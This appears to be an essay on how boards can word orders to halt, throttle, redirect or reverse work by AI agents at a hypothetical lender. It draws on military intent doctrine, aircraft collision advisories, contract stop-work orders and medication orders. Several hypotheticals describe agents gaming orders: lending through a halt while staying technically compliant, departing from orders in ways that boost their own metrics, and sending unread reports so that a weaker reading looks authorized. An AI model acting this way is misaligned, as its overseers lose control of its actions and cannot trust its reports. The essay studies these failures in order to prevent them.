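The conditions in the table are flawed as definitions of the four types, though. A lender that makes no loans satisfies r ≤ 50, so the throttle condition doesn't exclude a halt. It needs a minimum as well as a maximum, such as 45 to 50 loans a day. It also has to specify the period over which the rate is measured. In a 30-day month, limits of 50 loans a day and 1,500 a month allow the same total, but under the monthly limit the lender could continue at its old pace until the fifteenth.

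In practice, all four types of order require the lender to reach a condition and then keep it, so they don't divide neatly into keeping and achieving, either. Under a halt, the lender must first get to zero, which takes time if payments are under way, and under a throttle it must first get down to 50. If a reversal only had to be achieved, the lender could cancel all 600 loans on Friday and reissue them on Monday. The types differ more reliably in what the condition measures (new loans, old loans or the use of resources) and in the target for that measure.

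Breaches are harder to handle. Under Governatori's definition, a single loan on the third day of a halt violates the obligation, just as 100 loans a day would. He softens this by letting a further obligation compensate for a violation, as when a restaurant that fails to display its alcohol license must pay a fine. An organization that has compensated for every violation is "weakly compliant". Compensations can also form a chain, each applying if the one before it fails. The lender's chain might be to make no loans, cancel any loan it does make before paying it out, and sell any loan it can't cancel.

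This is a sensible way to handle accidents, but a lender could make 40 loans a day throughout a halt, sell every one of them, and remain weakly compliant. The halt would then make lending more expensive without stopping it. To prevent this, the board could accept compensation only for loans made by mistake, or only for the first few.

A reversal needs compensation more than a halt does, because the lender probably can't undo all 600 loans. Governatori allows compensation to be a less ideal outcome as well as a penalty, so selling a loan could count as compensation for not cancelling it, if the board agreed in advance. The board should also decide what happens after a missed deadline. If the lender has dealt with only 400 loans by then, a "perdurant" obligation, which remains in force after being violated, still requires it to deal with the other 200. A non-perdurant obligation lapses, and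 the lender owes only the penalty the board has set, if any.

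## What does military doctrine settle, and what does it leave to the subordinate?

Formal obligations like Governatori's work best when the person writing them can foresee what the organization will face. Military commanders often can't, and they may lose contact with their subordinates just as the plan fails. Armies therefore explain the purpose of an operation, so that subordinates can work out the rest themselves, and give certain words fixed meanings, so that subordinates don't have to interpret them.

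### What a statement of intent contains

A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. In the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the purpose is the broader reason for the operation, beyond the unit's immediate mission. The end state is the conditions that should exist when the operation ends. A U.S. commander may add key tasks, the main things the whole force has to do. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) includes a method instead of key tasks, along with resources and constraints where they matter.

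Both forces want the statement short enough to remember. The U.S. Army considers anything longer than a brief paragraph probably too long, and expects soldiers two levels down to understand the statement. Both also tell commanders to write it themselves and deliver it in person if they can, so that subordinates can ask questions. At the lender, the board's intent should therefore reach the agents who process single applications as well as those who report to the board. The agents processing applications might then be less likely to drop it the way agents in Shen and colleagues' study dropped other constraints.

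A mission-type order states what to achieve and why, and leaves the method to the subordinate. The U.S. Army calls this a mission order and describes it as a technique for writing orders, "not a separate type of order". The technique can therefore be used with any of the four types in this scheme. A board could order a halt in the mission style by telling the agents to make no new loans and letting them decide how to turn applicants away, or it could order the same halt by dictating every step.

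The approach comes from Prussia, whose officers studied Napoleon's victories, including his defeat of their army at Jena in 1806. Reformers concluded that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Later, Helmuth von Moltke used railways to spread his armies too widely to direct them all himself, so he had to guide them by a common objective. The German army wrote the approach into its drill regulations in 1888.

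The U.S. Army adapted the German approach to command in 1982. In *Comprehension or Confusion*, Coleman (1991), a Marine officer at the Army's staff college, warns against treating it as a way of writing orders and describes it as a habit of thought that German officers had developed over at least eighty years. An AI-run lender could quickly copy the paragraph on intent used in military orders, but it would still lack the shared training that helped officers interpret it.

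### Using intent to identify the order type

Suppose the lender's board adds a statement of intent to its order, "Pull back on small-business lending." These invented versions show how the purpose and end state could indicate a halt, a throttle, a redirect or a reversal.

| Order type | Purpose | End state |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Find out whether applicants are committing fraud | No new loans until the board has read the investigators' report |
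| Throttle | Keep enough cash for the winter | 45 to 50 new loans a day until March 1 |
| Redirect | Support farms that other lenders turn away | All former small-business capacity serving farms by October 1 |
| Reversal | Remove the risk from loans made under the old policy | None of the 600 loans on the books by December 31 |

The agents would identify the type of order mainly from the end state, not the purpose. If they knew only that the board wanted to keep enough cash for the winter, they could lend less, stop lending or sell old loans, so the order could still be a throttle, a halt or a reversal. The fraud inquiry might likewise require a complete stop, or only fewer loans while the agents check each applicant more carefully. Among the purposes in the table, only the one about farms comes close to settling the type by itself.

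The purpose helps when the agents can reach the end state without doing what the board wanted. Suppose they sell the 600 loans to another company and promise to buy back any that default. None of the loans is on the books on December 31, so the lender has reached the end state, but it still bears the risk of default. An assessor who knew only the end state would have to call this a complete success. Knowing the purpose lets the assessor see that the sale didn't do what the board wanted.

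An end state by itself suits a halt or a throttle poorly because, like one of Governatori's achievement obligations, it may have to be true only once. The halt and the throttle in the table avoid this problem by including the word "until", which turns an end state into a condition to maintain.

### The dispute over what intent should contain

Officers have argued about what an intent statement should contain since the U.S. Army revived the idea in 1982. Ettore (1993) wrote in *Commander's Intent Defined* that it was extremely rare to find two Marines with the same view of what commander's intent was. The Marine Corps University had just approved a standard definition that required the end state but made the purpose and the enemy's intentions and main weakness optional. Ettore expected that commanders short of time would usually give only the end state.

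His own examples suggest that they should give the purpose too. One begins, "Final result desired is to destroy the enemy radar equipment at Objective Bravo", and adds that this will deny the enemy early warning of later air attacks. If the enemy has moved the radar to the next hill, the stated result no longer helps, but Marines who know the purpose can go after the radar in its new position.

Coleman surveyed the Army's manuals, found numerous inconsistencies in how they treated intent, and concluded that the doctrine covered it inadequately. He also draws on the historian Martin van Creveld, who argued that delegating decisions moves uncertainty to other ranks rather than reducing it. Similarly, a board that writes "pull back" and trusts its agents to work out the rest passes its uncertainty down to them.

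Van Creveld thought that delegation also required uniform thinking, reliable action and complete confidence between superiors and subordinates. AI agents built on the same model might think more uniformly than any group of officers, but they could still all misunderstand the board in the same way.

Part of the dispute comes from confusing intent, the broad aim of an operation, with intentions, the plan for achieving it. Ryan draws this distinction in *Initiative and Intent*, another staff-college monograph, and found that commanders and doctrine writers had used the words interchangeably since the Army's manual of 1905. He thought the debate had focused on what commanders should supply and neglected what subordinates need to know to act without further orders.

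His distinction works well for "pull back", where the agents need to know both that the board wants less risk and how it plans to reduce it. If they know only the aim, they have to choose the order type themselves. A plan to make 50 loans a day tells them the type, but without the aim they can't adapt sensibly when something unexpected happens.

Ryan adds that subordinates making local decisions may fail to see how their actions affect everyone else. For instance, the lender's small-business agents might stop work and sit idle while its farm agents count on taking over their computing power. Each group's reading of the order could be defensible, but the two readings would still conflict.

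The Army even had to clarify the term "mission command", which it had been using for a philosophy, a function of headquarters and the information systems that supported it. Stenson and Crisco (2019), in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, report that this "created unforeseen ambiguity". The 2019 manual therefore brought back the older phrase "command and control" for much of what "mission command" had come to cover. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend acknowledged that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", partly because practice didn't match it.

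### When intent excuses a weaker reading

A subordinate who knows the commander's intent may depart from the letter of an order, and sometimes has to. Under the U.S. Army's rules, subordinates "must depart from their orders" when they can't contact their commander or have little time to seize an opportunity. If they are unsure whether to ask or act, they should act, provided they stay within the commander's intent. The Australian Defence Force has nearly the same rule.

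This freedom can give an organization a plausible excuse for interpreting an order as weaker than intended. Suppose the board orders a halt and explains that it wants to limit losses. The agents keep making 40 loans a day to their safest borrowers because they argue, perhaps correctly, that turning away good customers would make the losses worse.

Neither force's rules would justify the agents' departure from the order, though. Both forces expect subordinates to follow an order until the situation changes so much that it no longer fits, and to report any departure as soon as they can. An assessor could therefore ask what changed after the order arrived, whether the agents could have reached the board in time, whether the departure served the stated purpose, and whether they reported it promptly. Here nothing had changed and the board was available, so the agents should have either stopped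 or asked. If the departure also improved the agents' own performance figures, the assessor should examine their reasons more closely.

The U.S. Army wants subordinates, as far as possible, to report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander specifically refuses. This depends on the commander reading the reports, and agents could easily send more of them than a board can read. The lender's agents might write on Friday evening, "We take 'pull back' to mean 50 loans a day and will proceed." If no director reads the message until Monday, the agents will have followed the weaker reading all weekend, and it will look authorized.

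Both forces also favor action over inaction. Australian doctrine holds that neglecting an opportunity should bring more severe censure than an honest error of judgment. This makes sense in battle, where a delay can be fatal. Under a halt, however, the board has ordered inaction, so an agent that applied the military rule of thumb would wrongly choose to act when in doubt.

Australian doctrine also provides for the opposite approach, prescriptive command, in which the commander gives detailed instructions and expects strict compliance. The Australian Defence Force considers this appropriate when a miscalculation could be calamitous, and usually necessary for offensive cyber operations. It also recommends tighter control over teams with little experience or trust. A lender whose board can't yet predict what its agents will do probably belongs near the prescriptive end. But prescriptive command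 is slow and works badly when information stops flowing, so a board that used it for everything would lose much of the speed it wanted from AI agents.

These military lessons apply to the lender only by analogy. The Australian manual states that command "depends on actions only human beings can perform, despite the advance of technology". *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, a U.S. Army War College article, treats AI as a way to condense information while human commanders keep their freedom to decide. Neither is about AI agents that receive a commander's intent and act on it.

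### Intent grows old

An intent statement is most useful when the plan fails but the aim stays the same. In July 1943, high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. Small groups cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever enemy forces they found. They couldn't follow the plan, but they knew their aim was to protect the coming landing by sea, and that aim hadn't changed.

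Orders to halt, redirect or reverse an activity often come because the aim has changed, so subordinates who know the old aim well may misread them. In April 1864, General Ulysses S. Grant told General William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources for war, and left the method to him. Sherman replied with a plan and promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks.

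The exchange is a good example of a subordinate showing that he has understood. But suppose Grant had later ordered Sherman to "pull back". Sherman would have had a good reason to withdraw as little as possible, because a full retreat would have freed Johnston's troops to fight elsewhere. That reading would have been right if Grant's aims had not changed, but if they had, Sherman's thorough understanding of the earlier letter would have led him to misread the new order.

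The lender's agents are in a similar position if they have a standing goal of serving small businesses profitably. When the board writes "pull back", the agents will probably interpret the order in light of that goal and choose a modest throttle. The board can avoid this by stating its new intent with each order to change course and saying which earlier goals no longer apply.

### Hentsch's mission to the Marne

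A dispute from the First World War shows what can happen when a commander doesn't put the scope of an order in writing. On September 8, 1914, German armies were fighting near the Marne River in France. A wide gap had opened between the First and Second Armies on their right wing, and British and French troops were moving into it. The chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, a nephew of the earlier Moltke of the same name, was far away in Luxembourg and had poor contact with both armies. He sent a staff officer, Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, to visit the armies by car, with oral instructions and no written order.

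Hentsch reached the Second Army that evening. Its commander, Karl von Bülow, feared that the enemy would push through the gap and get behind him, and the officers discussed a retreat. Bülow ordered one the next morning, after Hentsch had left. Around midday Hentsch arrived at the First Army's headquarters, where the chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, objected that his troops were winning their own battle against the French. Hentsch told him that the Second Army was already withdrawing. He invoked the authority Moltke had given him and directed the First Army to retreat as well, which it did. The Germans fell back to the Aisne River and lost their hope of a quick victory in the west.

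Hentsch maintained that Moltke had given him full power to order a retreat if one became necessary. Moltke later said that Hentsch was only to tell the First Army where to go if it had to retreat, so that it could close the gap with the neighboring army. Hentsch asked for an inquiry, and in 1917 the high command cleared him of exceeding his authority. It concluded that he could give binding orders if a retreat on the right wing had already begun.

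In Hentsch's version, he could end an offensive that was still under way, while in Moltke's he could only steer a retreat that someone else had decided on. The inquiry's version depends on a condition, and it is debatable whether Hentsch met it. The Second Army was already retreating when he gave the First Army its instructions, but his conversation with Bülow the night before may have helped cause that retreat. A subordinate shouldn't be free to bring about the event that its powers depend on.

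A statement of purpose wouldn't have settled the dispute over who could decide to retreat and when, because all three accounts were consistent with closing the gap before the enemy could exploit it. One written sentence telling Hentsch whether he could order a retreat that nobody had yet begun would have helped far more. Similarly, if a director of the lender speaks to one agent, which then tells the others to stop lending, the others need to know what the director authorized, not just the first agent's account of the purpose.

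### Orders that carry their own names

Armed forces also use fixed terms that leave much less to interpretation. In U.S. joint operations, the name of an order sets how far a headquarters may go. A warning order gives notice that another order will follow. A planning order directs the staff to develop a plan before a higher authority has chosen a course of action, and an alert order directs planning for a course that the authority has approved. Unlike these two, an execute order allows the staff to start the operation.

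These names help prevent subordinates from acting on an order that was only meant to start preparations. If the lender's board is considering a halt, it could likewise send a warning order so that the agents can work out how to treat unfinished applications without yet turning anyone away. But the names don't distinguish among halts, throttles, redirects and reversals, because an execute order could begin any of them.

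A fragmentary order changes part of an earlier order without repeating the rest, which remains in force. This saves time, but the recipient has to read the two orders together, and an outdated statement of intent can stay in effect because nobody replaced it. If the board amended its lending policy with the line "Small-business loans: 50 a day", the agents would know the new number, but the old purpose would still apply.

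The U.S. Army's *FM 1-02.1*, a glossary of military terms, also gives many tasks fixed meanings. To "bypass" an enemy force, for example, is to avoid contact with it deliberately, so a unit that passes an enemy force without noticing it hasn't done the task. A "be-prepared mission" is one that a unit might have to carry out, so the unit has to get ready even though the order may not come.

Even these defined terms can have more than one meaning. "Block" can mean denying the enemy access to an area or using obstacles and fire to stop an attacker along a particular route. The Army defines a "bridgehead" as an area big enough to hold most of the force crossing an obstacle, while the Marine Corps uses the word for any ground held, or to be gained, on the enemy's side. A soldier and a Marine could each follow their own service's definition and disagree about whether they had taken a bridgehead.

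### Stopping fire

Some of the most exact terms are for stopping weapons. "Check firing" tells artillery crews to stop firing temporarily, and a separate command, "cancel check firing", releases them. This is a halt as defined here, and because a command ends it, crews don't have to guess whether the danger has passed. "Cancel" also has a fixed scope. It rescinds an earlier order, except one for a quantity or type of ammunition. It can't undo anything, since a fired shell will land regardless.

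A guided missile is different, because a crew may still be able to stop it after launch. The U.S. Air Force lists fire control orders among its three tools for managing an air defense battle. The U.S. Department of Defense long published these definitions of three such orders in its joint dictionary:

| Order | What the crew does | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Cease engagement | Stops the firing sequence against a particular target | Continue toward the target |
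| Cease fire | Stops firing at the target but keeps tracking it | Continue toward the target |
| Hold fire | Stops firing, as an emergency measure | The crew must prevent them from reaching the target, if technically possible |

Suppose a crew has two missiles in the air and a third ready to launch when it learns that the target may be a friendly aircraft. All three orders keep the third missile on the ground, but only "hold fire" also requires the crew to try to stop the two in flight.

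Loans that the lender has approved but not paid out are work in progress, like missiles in flight. The board could borrow the distinction by defining two kinds of halt. Under the first, the lender would approve no new loans but pay out those it had already approved. Under the second, it would also stop every payment it still could.

Orders need explicit definitions because ordinary English gives little help in telling them apart. In air defense, "hold fire" is a more drastic order than "cease fire", although it sounds milder, if anything, because people usually hold something they mean to resume. "Weapons hold" is a separate status, under which crews may still fire in self-defense or on a formal order. A crew that heard only "hold" wouldn't know which rule applied.

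Crews also have to know where to find a definition. The Army's general glossary has no entry for "cease engagement", "cease fire" or "check firing", so a newcomer would have to look in more specialized publications. An AI-run organization can avoid this search by keeping its definitions in one place and sending the current version with every order, which later matters for machine-readable formats.

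Air defense systems display some of these orders to their operators. *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, a U.S. military standard, provides separate symbols for cease engage, hold fire and cease fire, and attaches each to a single track, or one object the system is following. Either an operator or the system can impose a hold fire or a cease fire. A fourth symbol, for engage hold, shows that an automatic engagement is on hold. The lender could similarly mark each application as stopped, on hold or free to proceed, so that a halt on one group of borrowers wouldn't affect another.

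None of these terms means reversing a completed action. "Hold fire" comes closest, but it works only until the missile hits. The terms would be of little use to a board that wanted its 600 old loans undone.

### Using a fixed term and an intent together

Commanders can combine close control with freedom of judgment in a single operation. Before the attack on the French village of Hamel in 1918, the Australian general John Monash wanted tanks to lead. His subordinates preferred an infantry attack behind a moving artillery barrage, with the tanks in support. Monash thought either plan could work, so he accepted theirs. Because tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft had to act in step, he insisted that everyone keep to the plan once the fighting began. His troops took their objectives in 93 minutes.

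The lender's board could similarly divide its order into a fixed term for the type of order and a statement of intent to guide choices within it. It might write: "Halt small-business lending until we release you in writing. Pay out nothing further, including approved loans. We want to find out whether applicants are committing fraud before more money leaves." The agents could then use the stated purpose to decide which records to preserve and what to tell applicants, but not to justify a throttle.

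The halt and its purpose will sometimes conflict. Suppose one borrower has already passed the fraud inquiry, and withholding the payment would cost the lender a large penalty. Paying would serve the order's purpose but violate the halt. If the agents can reach the board, they should keep the halt in place and ask. If they can't, the military rule would let them depart from the order, which the board may not want. The board can settle this in advance by stating that the halt is binding even when it seems to defeat its purpose, or by listing the few payments that may still go out.

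## Do orders that name their own type prevent mistakes?

Fixed terms such as "hold fire" are meant to leave no doubt about what to do, but their definitions don't show how often people still get the order wrong. Civil aviation has some of the best figures on these errors, because radar records what an aircraft did in the seconds after a warning. U.S. government contracting and medicine also have named orders for stopping things, and both have had to deal with orders that arrived without the right name or didn't arrive at all.

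### "Adjust vertical speed, adjust"

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II, which tracks nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will come closest (Chludzinski, 2009, *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 Using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator*). When that time drops below a threshold, typically 25 to 30 seconds, the system issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb, descend or change the rate of either. Despite its name, the advisory works as an order, and pilots must follow it even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else.

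One of these advisories was "Adjust vertical speed, adjust." It always meant to climb or descend more slowly, at no more than 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet a minute. The first three limits made it a throttle, and the last made it a halt to climbing or descending. The voice in the cockpit didn't give the direction or the number, so the pilot had to read both from the instruments. According to *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a training presentation from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organization, this was the only advisory that didn't clearly communicate the required maneuver.

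Some pilots did the opposite of what the alert meant. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes a near-collision in which the pilot of an Airbus A319, climbing to 26,000 feet, responded by climbing much faster. *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), a briefing by IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, gives the example of an aircraft climbing at 2,500 feet a minute that should have slowed its climb to 1,000 but increased it to 4,500.

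The advisory's frequency varied by airspace. AeroSafety World's *Separation Anxiety* (2009) reports that it made up nearly two-thirds of all advisories in Europe, where it occurred mainly as aircraft approached assigned altitudes 1,000 feet apart. Around Boston, it was the first advisory in 92 of 992 encounters over six months of 2006, or about 9%.

The share of pilots who went the wrong way is harder to establish. IFALPA reports as many as 23 wrong responses a year in Europe but doesn't say how many of these advisories pilots received, so the count can't be converted to an error rate. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar report in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic of the Traffic Alert and Collision* that most pilots near Boston failed to respond promptly and correctly, and that a "relatively high percentage" moved in the opposite direction. Their analysis doesn't separate the vague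 advisory from the clearer ones.

Pilots who understood the advisory could still cause trouble while obeying it. The advisory was a throttle, so an aircraft that slowed its climb from 2,500 to 500 feet a minute was obeying it but still climbing. Some pilots overlooked the separate limit on altitude set by their controller and climbed through it, which could set off a "Climb, climb" advisory in an aircraft above them.

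Europe first tried explaining the advisory to pilots. EUROCONTROL published a bulletin on wrong reactions to it in October 2003, but European specialists later concluded that training alone hadn't worked. John Marksteiner of the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration was less sure that airlines needed new software, and in December 2008 he asked whether a cost-benefit analysis would justify refitting existing aircraft, or whether regulators could instead clarify what the advisory meant and train pilots better. The European Union went ahead and required the new software in new aircraft from March 2012 and in older ones by December 2015.

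### Replacing a throttle with a halt

Version 7.1 of TCAS II replaced all four forms of the advisory with "Level off, level off", which always means a vertical speed of zero. The pilot then stays level until the system announces "Clear of conflict" or issues another advisory. The new advisory is very close to a halt as defined here, with climbing or descending as the activity and "Clear of conflict" as the release.

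The designers therefore changed the order as well as its wording. They could have kept the four limits and announced something like "Reduce climb". Instead, they replaced the four limits with a single one, which gave the pilot less to look up but removed the option of climbing slowly. IFALPA warned that some aircraft would level off hundreds of feet short of their assigned altitude.

This trade seems to have worked well in aviation. AeroSafety World describes a EUROCONTROL analysis that applied the new advisory to 81 of the Boston encounters. The advisory caused no conflict with a third aircraft, and the analysts considered such a conflict extremely unlikely. The advisory could also replace a rapid series of increasingly strict limits with one instruction. But an aircraft needs to stay level only until the danger has passed, which usually takes less than a minute. A lender whose board wants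 50 loans a day all winter can't use a halt instead, however clear that order would be.

Chludzinski, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, tested version 7.1 in about 8.4 million simulated encounters. The encounters were based on aircraft tracks recorded in U.S. airspace, with maneuvers timed to be as difficult as possible for TCAS. An encounter counted as a near-collision if the aircraft passed less than 100 feet apart vertically. Version 7.1 also improved how the system reverses an advisory that isn't working, but Chludzinski identified the encounters whose outcome depended on the switch to "Level off".

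| Simulated situation | Near-collisions prevented by the new advisory | Near-collisions it caused |
|---|---|---|
| Both pilots follow their advisories | 0 | 0 |
| One pilot ignores the advisory | 40 | 4 |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 20 | 13 |
| Total | 60 | 17 |

These are tiny numbers out of 8.4 million, though the simulation wasn't designed to estimate the risk on an ordinary flight. Many of the gains came from the stricter instruction. If a pilot has to level off completely, the system can detect sooner that the pilot isn't responding and turn the other aircraft away in time. Some of the failures happened because the new advisory shifted a later one by one second.

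The simulation's results support the new maneuver, but they couldn't show whether the new words prevented misunderstanding, because every simulated pilot either followed an advisory perfectly or ignored it. None moved in the wrong direction, which was the mistake that had prompted the change.

### What pilots did with the new advisory

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They assumed that every aircraft had TCAS version 7.1. Of the 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, 759 were "Level off".

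They scored the responses in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the advisory requires. Method B gives the pilot five seconds to react, then checks whether the aircraft has changed speed as fast as a standard maneuver would allow. The two methods produce very different results for the same 759 advisories.

| Response after eight seconds | Method A | Method B |
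|---|---|---|
| Followed | 324 (43%) | 476 (63%) |
| Too weak, or no response | 83 (11%) | 245 (32%) |
| Opposite direction | 315 (42%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Excessive | 37 (5%) | 37 (5%) |

Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,500 feet a minute when the advisory sounds. The pilot takes five seconds to react and then slows the climb by about 483 feet a minute every second. Three seconds later the aircraft is still climbing at about 1,050 feet a minute. Method A can score this as an opposite response because the aircraft is going up when it should be level. Method B scores it as correct, since the pilot couldn't have done much better in the time available. Four seconds after that, the aircraft could be level.

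Method A's "opposite" category therefore includes many pilots who were only late. Among advisories that lasted at least 16 seconds, the share of responses it classed as opposite fell to 7% for descending aircraft and 14% for climbing ones. Even so, *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the controllers' federation IFATCA, cites Method A's results for all types of advisory, with 38% followed and 34% opposite. IATA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* recommends Method B to airlines, and Method B is the better choice for judging whether pilots understood the order. A lender's assessor could also mistake a late response for an opposite one by checking the loan count one minute after the board orders a halt.

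Neither method compares the new advisory with the old one, but a rough comparison is possible. Zeitlin and colleagues put European traffic at about 12.5 million flight hours a year in the 2000s, so 23 wrong-way responses a year works out to about 17 in nine million hours. Michalski and Drozdowski found one under Method B. The comparison mixes different years, airspaces and ways of counting, and 23 was the figure for a bad year. The drop is still large, and the earlier monitoring probably missed some cases, which would make the true drop larger.

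Clear wording doesn't fully explain how pilots respond, though. "Climb" and "Descend" are explicit orders, yet under Method B pilots correctly followed only 85 of 270 such advisories, or 31%. In 63 cases the pilot made no measurable response, and in nine the pilot went the wrong way. Leveling off may be easier to get right. Level-off advisories typically sound when an aircraft is nearing its assigned altitude at high speed, so many of the pilots were about to level off anyway. Some of the 63% who followed a level-off advisory would have produced much the same radar track without hearing it.

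A good score also doesn't prove a safer outcome. In a small subset of close encounters, six climbing aircraft that Method A scored as following "Level off" passed the other aircraft at an average vertical distance of 615 feet, while seven it scored as opposite averaged 872 feet. Michalski and Drozdowski warn against concluding that disobedience is safer, since the samples are small and many of the "opposite" responses were late. EUROCONTROL acknowledged that the study was "not well placed" to determine directly whether poor responses reduced safety, according to FlightGlobal.

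### Stop-work orders

The U.S. government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, include a standard contract clause, 52.242-15, that lets a contracting officer stop all or part of a contractor's work. The order must be in writing and "specifically identified as a stop-work order issued under this clause". The contractor must then comply immediately and take reasonable steps to keep costs down while the work is stopped.

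A stop-work order lasts up to 90 days unless both sides agree to extend it. Within that time the government must either cancel the order or terminate the work. If it does neither, the order expires and the contractor resumes work, which wouldn't happen under a halt as defined here. A lender that borrowed the term "stop-work order" without the definition might start lending again on the ninety-first day while its board thought the halt was still in force.

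Other standard clauses cover orders that a contractor might confuse with this one:

| Order | What the contractor does | How it ends | Closest order type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-work order | Stops the specified work | The government cancels it or terminates the work, or the time runs out | Halt with a built-in end |
| Suspension of work, for construction and design | Suspends, delays or interrupts the work | The contracting officer sets the period | Halt or throttle |
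| Change order | Does altered work within the contract's general scope | The altered terms remain in force | Usually redirect |
| Termination for convenience | Stops for good, cancels related subcontracts and hands over work in progress | It doesn't | Halt |

The names don't match the four types neatly. A change order can require a contractor to tear out a finished wall, which makes it partly a reversal. It can also delete some of the work, which makes it look like a partial termination. Courts and contract appeals boards have generally treated small deletions as changes and major ones as terminations. The distinction affects the contractor's pay, so both sides have a reason to argue about it.

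The order also needs more detail than its label gives. The regulation's guidance to contracting officers recommends that a stop-work order describe the work to be stopped and tell the contractor what to do about subcontracts and further orders for materials. It also says the officer should discuss the order with the contractor soon after issuing it and modify it if necessary. Once the government has decided to terminate, the guidance forbids using a stop-work order in place of a termination notice, which keeps officials from giving the decision a milder name.

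The clause's long-standing wording dates from 1989. The government began rewriting the whole regulation in 2025, so newer contracts may have different wording, and a contractor has to check its own contract.

### Constructive changes

Officials sometimes change a contract without issuing a change order. An inspector might reject work that meets the specifications and insist on a more expensive method, while saying the contract always required it. If an official with the necessary authority caused the change, the law can treat it as a "constructive change". The contractor may then claim more money or time, as it could after a formal change order. The instruction's type therefore depends on its effect, even if its label is missing or wrong.

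The standard changes clause for construction contracts, 52.243-4, includes part of this idea. It covers any written or oral order from the contracting officer that causes a change, including a "direction, instruction, interpretation, or determination". For the order to be treated as a change order, the contractor must notify the officer in writing of its date, circumstances and source, and state that it regards the order as a change order. With some exceptions, the contractor can't recover costs incurred more than 20 days before the notice.

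The lender could use a similar rule. Suppose a director tells one agent, "Nothing to restaurants this month." The agent would record who gave the instruction and when, and notify the board that it is treating this as a halt on restaurant loans until the end of the month. If the board only wanted stricter checks on restaurants, it could correct the agent before the month ended. The deadline for notifying the board would also prevent an agent from keeping quiet for six weeks and then choosing whichever classification suited it best.

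Termination has a similar safeguard. If the government terminates a contract for default and a court later finds that the contractor hadn't defaulted, the standard clause treats the termination as one for the government's convenience. The contractor still has to stop, but it gets the more generous settlement.

These corrections work because the dispute is mostly about money, which a court can award years later. An AI-run lender's mistake may be harder to repair. If it misreads a halt as a throttle and lends to 1,200 more people over a month, reclassifying the order afterward doesn't retrieve the money. The contract rules are good evidence of which confusions the government expected, but weaker evidence that naming the order prevents them, and we can't tell from the rules how many mistakes the labels prevent. Many orders in the 2025 foreign-aid freeze were explicitly called stop-work orders,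 and the parties still went to court over whether those orders remained in force.

### Holding, stopping and tapering medicines

Doctors distinguish several orders that a patient might simply call "coming off" a drug. Holding a drug pauses it, often until a test result or a procedure, while discontinuing it ends the order. Tapering lowers the dose in steps, often to zero. A resume order restarts a drug the patient had been taking.

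Confusing one type of order with another can be dangerous. If a surgeon holds a blood thinner before an operation and the ward treats it as discontinued, the patient may go home without protection against clots. A patient who has taken a steroid such as prednisone for months may need to taper it, because the body has reduced its own production of a similar hormone. Stopping it at once would be more harmful than the taper the doctor ordered.

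"Resume" can also be ambiguous, because it refers to an earlier order without repeating it. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has long prohibited blanket orders to resume a patient's previous medications. The doctor has to order each drug again, which means thinking about its dose. A board that has halted lending should likewise state the rate at which lending will restart. If a throttle had already cut lending from 100 loans a day to 50 when the halt began, "resume lending" could mean either rate.

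Outside hospitals, a clear order may never reach the person who has to act on it. When a doctor discontinues a drug in the clinic's records, its refills may stay active at the pharmacy. In *Pharmacy Dispensing of Electronically Discontinued Medications* (2012), Allen and Sequist followed about 84,000 prescriptions that doctors in a large group practice had stopped electronically. Pharmacies later dispensed about 1.5% of them.

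CancelRx is an electronic message that tells a pharmacy's software to cancel a particular prescription. The pharmacy replies to accept or refuse the cancellation. Watterson and colleagues (2021), in *CancelRx*, studied its introduction at an academic health system in October 2017. They compared clinic and pharmacy records for the 12 months before and the 12 months after, using an interrupted time series, which looks for a sudden break from the existing trend. The share of prescriptions that clinics had discontinued and the pharmacy's records also showed as discontinued rose from 34% to 93%.

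The jump was so large and sudden that CancelRx probably caused most of it, even though this was a single health system. But before CancelRx, the pharmacy often received no order at all, so the result mostly shows the value of delivering an order to the system that has to carry it out, rather than the value of making a vague order clear. A lender's board could likewise write a clear halt order that never reaches the agent releasing payments.

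Matching records also don't fully measure what happens to patients. Before CancelRx, two-thirds of the discontinued prescriptions were still active at the pharmacy, whereas Allen and Sequist found that pharmacies dispensed only 1.5%. The studies covered different places and drugs, but the gap suggests that most leftover prescriptions never lead to another sale. Even when the pharmacy cancels a prescription, the patient may still have tablets at home.

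### When the receiver would rather carry on

Most of these receivers had little to gain from misreading the order. A pilot who speeds up toward another aircraft is almost certainly making an honest error, and a pharmacist earns little from one unwanted refill. Better wording and delivery can correct honest errors, but they may not be enough for a lender whose agents profit from each new loan and so have a reason to misread the order.

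The aviation data contain hints of what happens when a clear order conflicts with something the receiver wants. Pilots normally want to reach the altitude their controller has assigned, and Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots often delay their response to "Level off" until they reach it. EUROCONTROL's training presentation repeatedly tells pilots to level off promptly, not at the next standard altitude. In everyday flying, pilots level off at the end of a climb, so they can easily take the advisory to mean "level off when you arrive." The new label specified the rate but still allowed pilots to think they could start later.

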